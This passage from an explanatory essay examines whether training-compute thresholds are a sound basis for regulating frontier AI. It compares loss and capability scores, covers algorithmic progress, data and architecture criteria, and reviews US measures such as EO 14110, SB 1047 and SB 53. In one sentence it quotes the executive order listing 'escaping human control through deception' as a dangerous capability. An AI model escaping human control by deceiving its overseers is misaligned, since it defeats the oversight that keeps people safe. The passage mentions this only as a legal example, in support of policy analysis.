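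| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies' losses are on different scales, so only comparisons within a company are meaningful. From GPT-4o to o3, the capability score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. Among the four released Claude models of 2026 in the table, each fall in loss came with a higher score. But an internal Anthropic model from August 2026 had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238) and also a lower score (175.8). Loss therefore seems to be a fairly good guide to how models rank in capability if their post-training is similar, but a poor one otherwise. The scores come from Anthropic, which tested Claude models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's models only in the form available to the public.

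The capability gained from a given drop in loss isn't constant either. METR, an independent evaluator, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about 4 to 10 times faster since the start of 2026 than before, but capability scores had not sped up comparably.

These figures count against Heim and Koessler's 2024 view that post-training was unlikely to lift a model to the level of one with orders of magnitude more pre-training compute. The exact gap between o3 and GPT-4.5 is not public, but o3 surpassed GPT-4.5, which was the larger model. Heim and Koessler also advised regulators to count only pre-training compute. At the time, fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. Their advice is much less sound now that reinforcement learning can account for a large share of a developer's training, as it did for Thomson.

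### A first filter

Because compute is a crude proxy, Heim and Koessler want regulators to use it only as an initial filter. When a model crosses the threshold, its developer would notify the government, test the model and assess its risks. The results would then determine which safeguards the developer needs. In general, they argue, the cruder the measure, the cheaper and more reversible the duties it triggers should be. Some precautions, such as securing the model against theft, can start at the threshold, but the developer should be able to drop them if tests show they are unnecessary.

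Regulators in other fields work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level and carries out a fuller risk assessment only if it does. The European Union's Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, although a platform that large is not necessarily harmful.

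If a harmless model crosses the compute threshold, its developer runs some unnecessary tests, but nobody has to test a dangerous model that stays below it, so no later step corrects the mistake. Calling compute a first filter is therefore a good answer to the complaint that some large models are harmless, but a weaker answer to the complaint that smaller models may be dangerous. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower to allow for better post-training, but that margin will be too small if progress exceeds it.

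### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her central claim that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She concludes that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". One of her reasons is that extra computation during use can make a model more capable, and a count of training operations doesn't include it.

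Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises relevant problems but misjudges the purpose of thresholds and misdescribes the laws that contain them. They still cite her when they call compute a crude proxy, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) cites her when it describes thresholds as "simple and clean, albeit imprecise". The two sides agree that compute thresholds are imprecise but disagree about whether they are still worth using.

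Hooker's claim that the relationship between training compute and capability changes quickly has held up well. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* lists several cases from 2024 in which a developer's mid-sized or small model caught up with its previous best. Google described Gemini 1.5 Pro as broadly similar to the larger Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and later said that the small Gemini 2.0 Flash outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro on key benchmarks. Anthropic made the same claim about Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its larger predecessor, Claude 3 Opus. These comparisons are the companies' own.

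Compute can also be a poor guide to capability when models are the same age. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet both came out in February 2025. Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (reproduced in Willison, 2025). GPT-4.5 was a much bigger project, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 3.5 points higher in Kaplan's comparison.

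Some of these small models may be strong because of compute that their own totals leave out. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, as summarised by Understanding AI, Anthropic finished training a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, but did not release it, and instead used it to generate training data and score answers for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was cheaper to run. If so, Sonnet's results are better evidence that it is hard to decide which models' compute to count than that compute predicts capability poorly.

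Training compute predicts capability best when the gap in compute between models is large. Among general-purpose models of the same year, one trained with 10^26 FLOP will almost certainly be more capable than one trained with 10^22. Compute is much less reliable when two models differ by a factor of three or four, because differences in data, algorithms and post-training can easily outweigh a gap of that size. A compute threshold is therefore a good way to exclude the great majority of models, but it is unreliable for the few close to the threshold, where most disputes will arise.

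Hooker's conclusion that thresholds will fail depends on their staying fixed. Heim and Koessler expect regulators to revise them, but it is not always clear whether to raise or lower them. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold. Regulators have reason to raise it if models above it turn out to be safe, or if falling prices bring many small developers within its scope.

### Effective compute

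Effective compute combines the size of a training run with the quality of the methods. It is the amount of compute that a developer would have needed to get the same result with the methods of a chosen base year:

effective compute = C × g^t

C is the actual training compute, g is the factor by which algorithms improve each year, and t is the number of years since the base year. A better algorithm typically lowers k in the scaling law. If α is 0.15, lowering k by about 15% reduces the loss as much as tripling the compute would.

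The same formula, turned round, shows how quickly a fixed threshold loses its meaning. Suppose that a certain level of capability takes 10^26 FLOP to reach in the base year:

| Years later | Compute needed if algorithms improve 3x a year | Compute needed if they improve 6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

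Developers could reach this level without crossing the European Union's threshold of 10^25 after about 2.1 years at the slower rate, or about 1.3 years at the faster rate. Legislators who wanted the threshold to keep pace would need to know which rate is right, because the two estimates differ by a factor of eight after three years.

Heim and Koessler regard effective compute as a better proxy for risk than raw compute, but much harder to measure. A developer can count operations from its own records, but measuring effective compute also requires comparing the results of old and new methods, which developers usually keep secret. Effective compute is therefore closer to a measurement of capability, expressed in units of compute, than to a count of operations, and it loses some of the simplicity that made compute attractive.

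### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of a little under 3x a year. Their range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to gains of 5.3x to 1.8x a year. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues used a method based on benchmark scores and estimated larger gains.

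Such differences arise partly from the choice of what to hold constant. A study that measures progress by loss would find almost none between GPT-4o and o3, while one that uses capability scores would find a great deal. Part of that gain came from additional reinforcement learning, so the result also depends on whether researchers count the compute used for that training.

The measured gain from an innovation can also depend on the size of the training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary model at 10^20 FLOP but 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A university team testing the design on small models would find almost no progress, while a large company training at 10^25 FLOP would find a fourfold gain. In the scaling law, such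 an innovation raises α as well as changing k, so no single value of g describes its effect.

Estimates of how quickly compute requirements fall can also combine developers that reach a capability first with those that catch up later. A developer that learns from a stronger model's outputs may need far less compute to reach an existing level of capability than the developer that reached it first, so a rate based on followers will look faster than one based on leaders. Regulators would need the followers' rate to set a threshold meant to catch any model with a given ability, and the leaders' rate to judge how much compute the next advance will take.

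### GPT-5

According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier generation of GPT was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training compute to continue the trend. But Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released months earlier. OpenAI has not published the compute used for either model.

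Transformer gives two explanations. One is a shortage of chips. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. On 200,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, the run would take nearly five months, and OpenAI also needed chips to serve users and run experiments. The other explanation is that researchers had found more efficient ways to use compute to improve performance than a larger pre-training run.

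OpenAI's loss figures are consistent with the second explanation. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi observes that pre-training loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He infers that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. He adds that the published curve may not fully correct for a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens.

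The episode is consistent with scaling laws, because they predict what happens when a developer uses more compute and keeps its methods the same, and OpenAI changed its methods. It also shows that a company's newest and best model need not come from its largest training run. A regulator who looked only at pre-training compute would have ranked GPT-5 below the model it surpassed. Epoch AI's researchers expected the pause to be temporary and GPT-6 to use more pre-training compute than GPT-4.5. Loss started to fall again with GPT-5.3, but OpenAI credits both research and investment in compute, so the fall alone doesn't show how large the newer runs were.

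### Claude models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that outsiders tend to overestimate the compute behind Claude. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that he said most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan said the same in his article that day and, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, added that many of the models used far less.

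Outsiders had reason to expect more training compute. Around the start of 2025, estimates based on the number of chips available to Anthropic put the training compute of its current or coming models at 1 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and that of its late-2025 models at up to 10^27. Such estimates assume that a company devotes most of its chips to a single training run for months. Kaplan says that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, but that much of it goes to experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

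The claim is plausible. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, used about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms improved 3x a year, matching Grok 3 in December 2026 would take about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The leading Claude models of 2026 are far more capable than Grok 3. If they stayed well below 10^26 FLOP, either algorithms have improved faster than 3x a year or Anthropic trains much more efficiently than xAI did. McCandlish believes Anthropic is more efficient than its competitors, though he acknowledges Anthropic cannot see their data.

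According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks total training compute now reflects capability much less well than loss does, because algorithmic progress now dominates. He expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even without slowing its research. If he is right, a threshold at that level could miss the leading models and fail to trigger further testing of the models that most need it.

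Anthropic has mixed interests in publishing this information. The disclosure advertises the company's efficiency, but it also supports its proposal for a lower threshold of 10^25, which McCandlish says might affect Anthropic more than most other developers. He also accepts that the disclosure weakens Anthropic's competitive position.

The statement leaves out most of what a regulator would need. The word "most" does not identify which models stayed below 10^26, and Anthropic does not appear to have published compute totals for individual models or its counting method. OpenAI and Google do not seem to have responded with their own compute figures, and Epoch AI does not seem to have published a response. Microsoft followed OpenAI in publishing a loss figure, but that figure does not reveal how much compute was used.

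Whether the claim holds legally could depend on how compute is counted. If Anthropic counted only each model's main training run, some totals could pass 10^26 once it added the compute for reinforcement learning and private synthetic data, as the European Commission's rules require. No outside body is known to have checked the figures. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, so the evaluators could compare the claim with the training records.

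## Data and architecture as criteria

Popular accounts of frontier models seldom mention FLOP. They more often describe a model that has learned from an enormous amount of data, has a huge number of parameters or uses a new architecture (network design). Parameter counts make good headlines. When the French company Mistral opened a preview of its latest model in October 2026, Franzen (2026) put the count in the title, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. A few months earlier, fans had invented a Mistral model as a joke and given it 30 trillion parameters, according to *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026).

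Size used to be a reasonable guide to a model's ability, because developers published it and the two rose together. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion a year later. But Google's Switch Transformer, a research model from 2021, had about 1.6 trillion, more than Mistral's largest model has in 2026.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI included "at least tens of billions of parameters" in its definition of a dual-use foundation model, and Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act lists parameters, data and modalities among the factors the Commission may consider. However, the main numerical thresholds are set in computing operations, partly because a developer can make up for fewer parameters with more data.

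DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that the same compute would produce a better model if used to train one a quarter of the size on four times as much text. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and outperformed Gopher. A rule based on parameter count would have ranked Gopher far above Chinchilla. By the formula 6 × N × D, the two used nearly the same compute, about 5 × 10^23 FLOP for Gopher and 6 × 10^23 for Chinchilla.

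### How much data a compute threshold implies

Hoffmann and colleagues' results suggest about 20 training tokens for each parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out the derivation. It starts from a scaling law with separate terms for the size of the model and the amount of text:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is again the loss that nothing can remove. The term with N is the loss due to having too few parameters, and the term with D is the loss due to too little text. Since compute is proportional to N × D, a developer with a fixed budget can enlarge the model only by cutting the number of tokens, which lowers one term and raises the other. The best choice is the point where a small change in either direction no longer reduces the total. In the experiments, α and β came out nearly equal. If they are exactly equal, the best ratio is:

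D / N = (B / A)^(1/α)

This expression does not include compute, so the same ratio suits small and large budgets. If α is 0.35 and B is about 2.85 times A, the ratio is 20.

Putting D = 20N into the compute formula gives C = 120 × N², which converts any threshold into a model size and an amount of data:

| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 0.03 trillion | 0.6 trillion |
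| 10^25 FLOP | 0.29 trillion | 5.8 trillion |
| 10^26 FLOP | 0.91 trillion | 18 trillion |

A separate data threshold would add nothing for developers that keep to the ratio, because any of them that reaches 10^26 FLOP will also have used about 18 trillion tokens. The last row is a long extrapolation, however, because according to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their results to more than 400 models, the largest with a little over 16 billion parameters and none trained on more than 500 billion tokens. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) also found the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter nearly optimal on the Pile, a public text collection that Hoffmann and colleagues had not used.

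Developers now depart widely from the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts GPT-3 and Gopher at one or two tokens per parameter and Meta's Llama 3 8B at roughly 1,900. The rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. That cost rises with the number of active parameters and the number of tokens produced, so a company with many users may save money overall by training a smaller model for longer.

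The reduction in quality is modest. If both exponents in the equation above are 0.35, moving from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter at the same compute shrinks the model to about a third of its size and raises the removable loss by about 8%. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that OLMo-7B, an open research model, used 17.5 times the number of tokens given by the rule, and that almost all recent models of that size also exceeded the rule's number.

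Meta's Llama 3 family, including the 405B model from the earlier calculation, shows why the amount of data makes a poor criterion:

| Model | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Approximate training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Llama 3 70B | 15 trillion | 210 | 6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |

All three models were trained on about the same amount of text, but the largest used about 50 times as much compute as the smallest, and only the largest was a plausible frontier model in 2024. A data threshold could not separate these three, though it could exclude models trained on very little text.

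Because the ratio of training tokens to parameters varies so much, a compute threshold implies only a broad range of data sizes. At 10^26 FLOP, a developer would need about 18 trillion tokens at a ratio of 20, 58 trillion at 200 and 178 trillion at 1,900.

### What a token count leaves out

A token from a careful proof and a token from an advertisement count equally towards D, although the model may learn much more from the proof. *Chinchilla Scaling* cites 2024 work that found the best number of tokens per parameter falls as data quality rises. A developer with better text and a fixed budget should therefore train a larger model on fewer tokens. If regulation applied only above a certain D, that developer might avoid it because its data was better.

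Data quality also has no accepted unit. Developers usually compare two collections of text by training a small model on each and testing both models. A legal criterion for data quality would therefore measure capability, and would be hard to apply because companies rarely let outsiders see their data.

Thomson, the Thomson Reuters model, suggests how much a small, selected dataset can change a model's performance. Chen and colleagues rephrased, filtered and de-duplicated documents, and steered human experts towards subjects that the existing data covered thinly. The 200 billion tokens they prepared for continual pre-training would add only about 0.6% to a 36-trillion-token training run. Yet Thomson scored 75.3 for handling long texts, up from 53.0 for the Qwen model it started from, and 85.7 on an outside benchmark of legal agent work, up from 70.6. Its coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9.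 Reinforcement learning also contributed, so the data cannot explain all of the difference. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control over the data behind the original Qwen model, which would make it hard for them to meet any rule that required a developer to document data quality.

Synthetic data makes the token count even less informative, because a developer can generate as many tokens as it can pay for. A small set of mathematical problems with checked solutions may add much more to a model's capability than a trillion tokens of reworded web pages. Readers cannot tell from the token count which kind of data the developer used or how capable the model that generated it was.

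Images and sound also complicate token counts. A model typically cuts a picture into small squares and turns each into something like a token. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels yields 4,096 squares if each is 16 pixels wide, but 1,024 if each is 32 pixels wide. Two developers could therefore report very different totals for the same pictures. This is less of a problem for the compute formula, because a model that processes more tokens does perform more operations.

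Handling more modalities gives a model more uses, but doesn't necessarily make it more capable. Mistral's Small 4 accepts both text and images, yet uses only 6 billion parameters per token. Mistral's documentation page *Models* even appears to list a 3-billion-parameter text and image model, which it describes as "tiny", under "Frontier Models". DeepSeek's R1 handled only text, but was among the strongest models available in January 2025. Similarly, Mistral trained Large 4 on more than 160 languages, which makes it useful to more people but doesn't by itself place it ahead of a model trained on fewer.

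### Transformers and mixture-of-experts

Nearly all well-known language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, most of which have two parts. The first is attention, which updates each token's numbers with information from earlier tokens, giving more weight to the relevant ones. In "She paid the cheque into the bank", for instance, "cheque" helps show that "bank" is a financial institution. The second is a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately and usually contains most of the parameters. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers into a probability for every possible next token.

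In an ordinary, or "dense", transformer, nearly every parameter is used to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces most of the feed-forward networks with sets of smaller ones called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts in a layer, sends the token to the few with the highest scores and combines their outputs. Training determines which experts process which tokens, and the division need not match subjects such as law or medicine. Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026) explains that the technique lets a developer enlarge a model without using all of it for each new piece of text.

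"Number of parameters" can therefore mean either the total or the number active for each token. Mistral Small 4 has 119 billion parameters and uses 6 billion per token, so it would meet the US order's condition of "at least tens of billions" by the total but not by the active count. The order did not specify which to use.

### Mistral Large 4 under both counts

Mistral Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters. According to Maier, 49 billion of them are active for each token, or 52 billion including the layers that convert tokens into numbers and numbers into predictions. For each token, the router picks 4 of 128 experts, and one more expert processes every token. If all the experts are the same size, each has about 8 billion parameters spread over the layers, and about 12 billion parameters lie outside the experts.

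For any token, the unselected experts perform no calculations and receive no adjustment, so the compute formula should use the active parameters. The table shows how many tokens it would take to reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and how much compute the formula gives for 36 trillion tokens, as many as some earlier Qwen models processed.

| Value used for N | Tokens needed for 10^25 FLOP | Compute for 36 trillion tokens |
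|---|---|---|
| 49 billion (active) | 34 trillion | 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 52 billion (active, with first and last layers) | 32 trillion | 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1.05 trillion (total, a mistake) | 1.6 trillion | 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP |

Anyone who used the total would overstate the compute by a factor of 21, and could conclude that Large 4 had crossed California's threshold of 10^26 as well as the European one.

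Mistral does not appear to have published the number of training tokens, but the hardware method provides a rough check. Franzen reports that training took roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, while Mistral puts the number at 3,800. At the peak speed of the Blackwell chips that trained Thomson, 3,800 chips could perform at most about 4.4 × 10^25 operations in 60 days. The total of 2.3 × 10^26 is therefore impossible, even with 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles the peak speed.

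Utilisation of 23% would have been enough to reach 10^25 FLOP. The typical range of 30% to 50% gives 1.3 to 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but that would correspond to 45 to 75 trillion tokens, an unusually large amount. Utilisation may have been lower, or some of the two months may have gone to other stages of training. The developers of the Beam model reported 18% utilisation, which would give only 8 × 10^24 FLOP here. Large 4 is therefore probably, but not certainly, above the European threshold. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports finding nothing in the company's documents about how Mistral classifies the model under the AI Act.

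The total number of parameters still matters to anyone who wants to run the model, because the router may choose any expert, so all of them have to be in memory. At one byte per parameter, Large 4 needs about 1,050 gigabytes. According to news.at, the examples in the model's documentation all use eight graphics processors, so it is not suitable for a home computer.

Total parameter counts can also exaggerate how fast models grow. Mistral (2025) announced that Large 4's predecessor had 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion were active. Large 4's total is 56% higher, but its active count is only 20% higher. Its size has not put it in the lead either, and Maier rates it "mid-pack".

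### Whether novelty has ever defined the frontier

In at least one early definition, by Shevlane and colleagues, a difference in a model's design, including its architecture, could help it qualify as a frontier model. An unfamiliar design raised concern because evidence from older models might not apply. The model also had to be highly capable, and it could qualify through its scale or abilities instead of its design.

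The history of the leading models gives little reason to put more weight on novelty as a criterion. The original transformer was a fairly small system for tasks such as translation. GPT-3 used almost the same design as GPT-2, and most of its advantage came from having over a hundred times as many parameters and training on more text. Mixture-of-experts dates to research in the early 1990s but became common in large language models only decades later.

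A rule that required novelty would also have perverse results, because it would cover the first company to adopt a new design but not a competitor that copied the design and trained a better model.

### Reasoning as a change of method

The largest recent change came from training. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards chains that lead to good answers. OpenAI has not published o1's design, but the model's pre-training loss matched GPT-4o's in Kaplan's comparison, which suggests that the two share a base model or have very similar ones.

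DeepSeek provided clearer evidence in January 2025. It applied reinforcement learning to its existing V3 base model, leaving the architecture and the parameter count (671 billion, 37 billion of them active) unchanged. During that training, the accuracy of the resulting model, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% on problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition for school students.

Mistral Large 4 changed in a similar way within a month. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reports that at the preview on 6 October 2026, Mistral said the reinforcement learning run was "still in flight". The company released the weights on 29 October, after three more weeks of this training. By then, according to Mistral, the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, had risen from 28% to 41%, and it needed 30% fewer output tokens. These comparisons are the company's own, but a 13-point rise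 is unlikely to be noise. Under a definition based only on data size, parameters or network design, the two versions would count as the same model.

Reasoning training was new in 2024, but it quickly stopped being distinctive, since R1 came only four months after o1. Companies can now train even small models this way. Mistral calls Large 4 a "hybrid" model because it combines direct answers with reasoning; the term does not describe the network's architecture.

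Performance can vary even when the model stays the same. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) collected published scores for 34 models and used each model's coding score to predict its score on graduate-level science questions. When GPT-5.4 ran with more inference compute, its science score rose by 7.8 percentage points relative to that prediction. This is a single comparison from published scores, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

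### Alternatives to the transformer

Several developers have tried to replace attention because it compares every token with every earlier one, which takes a lot of computation for long texts. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A state-space model instead keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it with each token. Its computation grows only in proportion to length, but the summary can lose details that attention would retrieve. Hybrid models use a mechanism of this kind in most layers and full attention in the rest.

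Hybrids have come closest to the frontier. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, the starting point for Thomson, uses a form of attention that needs less computation in three out of four layers. Chen and colleagues rate it as broadly comparable to the frontier of November 2025, a few months before its release. After they trained it further, it came close to Claude Opus 4.8 in their tests, which give much weight to legal work. These results are strong evidence that a hybrid can compete at the frontier, but they don't show that one has led.

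Other developers have had mixed results. The Chinese company MiniMax used a less compute-intensive form of attention in most layers of its M1 model in June 2025, then returned to full attention for M2 in October, explaining that the savings had weakened complex reasoning. Moonshot AI reported the same month that its hybrid Kimi Linear outperformed full attention in a like-for-like comparison, but the model had only 3 billion active parameters.

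Diffusion language models depart further from the usual method. They start with masked or random text and improve many positions at once over several passes, instead of writing one token after another. This can make them very fast. Google presented an experimental one, Gemini Diffusion, in May 2025. By Google's own figures, it roughly matched the company's small Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite at coding but did much worse on graduate-level science questions. No diffusion or pure state-space model seems to have led the general rankings since.

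OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the full architectures of their leading models, so one of them may already use a hybrid architecture, and outsiders could not apply a criterion based on architectural novelty. A regulator with access to the design could use architecture more narrowly, to decide which parameters to count in the compute formula and whether the formula applies at all. Architecture can also justify testing a model below the compute threshold, because the scaling laws behind the threshold come almost entirely from transformers, and a different design might get more capability from the same number of operations.

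## Compute lines and developer size in United States law

American lawmakers have mostly relied on a single threshold for training compute, 10^26 operations, rather than on data or architecture. A 2023 presidential order first gave this threshold legal force, and California, New York and Illinois have since adopted it. Most of these measures add a second test, based on either the cost of the training run or the developer's revenue.

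### Executive Order 14110 and the choice of 10^26

Executive Order 14110 required companies to report to the federal government if they were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or had shown that they intended to. The main definition covered models that performed well at dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* reproduces the order's examples of these tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and escaping human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to block such uses.

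A company could not easily apply that definition to a model it had not yet trained, so the order used its temporary threshold of 10^26 operations until the Department of Commerce wrote technical conditions. The threshold for biological models was lower, at 10^23. These models are usually far smaller than language models, so the general threshold would probably have missed all of them.

The figure of 10^26 had little scientific basis. In their Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) found nothing in the machine-learning literature to suggest that models above it are particularly likely to be capable of catastrophe. They write that most supporters treated it as a rough way to capture the generation after GPT-4, Gemini 1.5, Llama 3 and Claude 3. (Their paper mistakenly gives 10^26 as a number of operations per second.) No model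 on the market had crossed the threshold when President Biden signed the order, and GPT-4 had used about a fifth as much compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. Companies could therefore keep selling their existing models without new duties, and they had notice that their next ones might be covered.

Maldonado names xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model to pass 10^26 operations. President Trump had revoked the order a month earlier, before any known model had met its general compute test. His own Executive Order 14409 uses capability instead. Epoch AI projects that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the 10^26 threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

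### SB 1047 and the cost of a training run

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have imposed much heavier duties at the same threshold. Developers of "covered models" would have had to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who failed to do so. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the bill also called for outside audits and a "kill switch" to shut a model down.

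The definition of a covered model changed as the bill went through the legislature. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. The performance clause was meant to catch later models that reached the same ability with less compute. After critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, the state Assembly replaced the clause with a cost test. In the final version, a model had to use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, at average cloud prices when training began.

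The compute thresholds in the two versions would have diverged over time. If algorithms improve 3x a year, a model trained in 2026 needs about 1.1 × 10^25 operations to match a 10^26 model from 2024, and the May version would have covered it. The final version's cost test would have raised the threshold instead. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 70 million H100 hours, or $126 million at $1.80 an hour, so at first the test would have excluded no model above 10^26 operations. But if the compute that a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, a $100 million run reaches about 1.5 × 10^26 operations after two years and 3 × 10^26 after four. On these assumptions, by 2028 the May version would have covered models trained with about 1/240 of the compute that the final version required.

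The result also depended on the developer's own cost assessment, which the bill accepted if it was reasonable. Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million at the same hourly price, which implies more computation per chip-hour. By their figures, the bill would not have covered a run just over the compute threshold, even on the day it took effect.

The final version also covered a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. An earlier draft had the same compute figure for fine-tuning but no cost test, according to a California Assembly analysis. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have set the compute figures. It would have revised the definition every year, subject to a board's approval. The bill itself set the dollar amounts, so only new legislation could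 have changed them.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of the bill's threshold argued that the state could not switch to other metrics as the technology changed, so the law might come to cover routine development while missing smaller models that reached worrying capabilities more efficiently. OpenAI released o1-mini the same month, which supported the critics' point about smaller models. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, although it outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

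### California, New York and Illinois

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a compromise that Wiener also wrote. It kept the compute threshold, dropped the liability rules and mainly required disclosure. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a large model built for a single purpose does not count.

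New York's RAISE Act originally had a similar compute threshold with a $100 million cost test, and also covered models distilled from frontier models. According to Maldonado, amendments in March 2026 replaced the cost test and the distillation clause with California's language. Illinois used the same wording in SB 315.

| Measure | Compute threshold | Added test | What is counted | Who may change the threshold | Status and date |
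|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None in the temporary definition | Compute used in training, without further detail | Department of Commerce | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
| SB 1047, final version | 10^26, or 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | Training cost above $100 million, or $10 million for fine-tuning | Original training and fine-tuning, each with its own threshold | Government Operations Agency, from 2027 | Vetoed September 2024 |
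| SB 53 (California) | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, for the fullest duties | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | State legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, before amendment (New York) | 10^26 | Compute cost above $100 million | Training compute; distilled models also covered | State legislature | Replaced March 2026 |
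| RAISE Act, as amended (New York) | 10^26 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | State legislature | Takes effect January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | 10^26 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | State legislature | Enacted by August 2026 |

Without New York's distillation clause, the version of a model that customers use may fall below the threshold even though its parent model is above it.

California's law seems not to treat a small company as a frontier developer if it adds 10^22 operations to an open-weight model that someone else trained with 10^26. The law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. The wording leaves some doubt because the compute for a frontier model includes both the original training run and later modifications. Read alone, that rule could cover anyone who lightly fine-tunes a large model. SB 1047 had addressed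 fine-tuning more explicitly by giving it a separate threshold.

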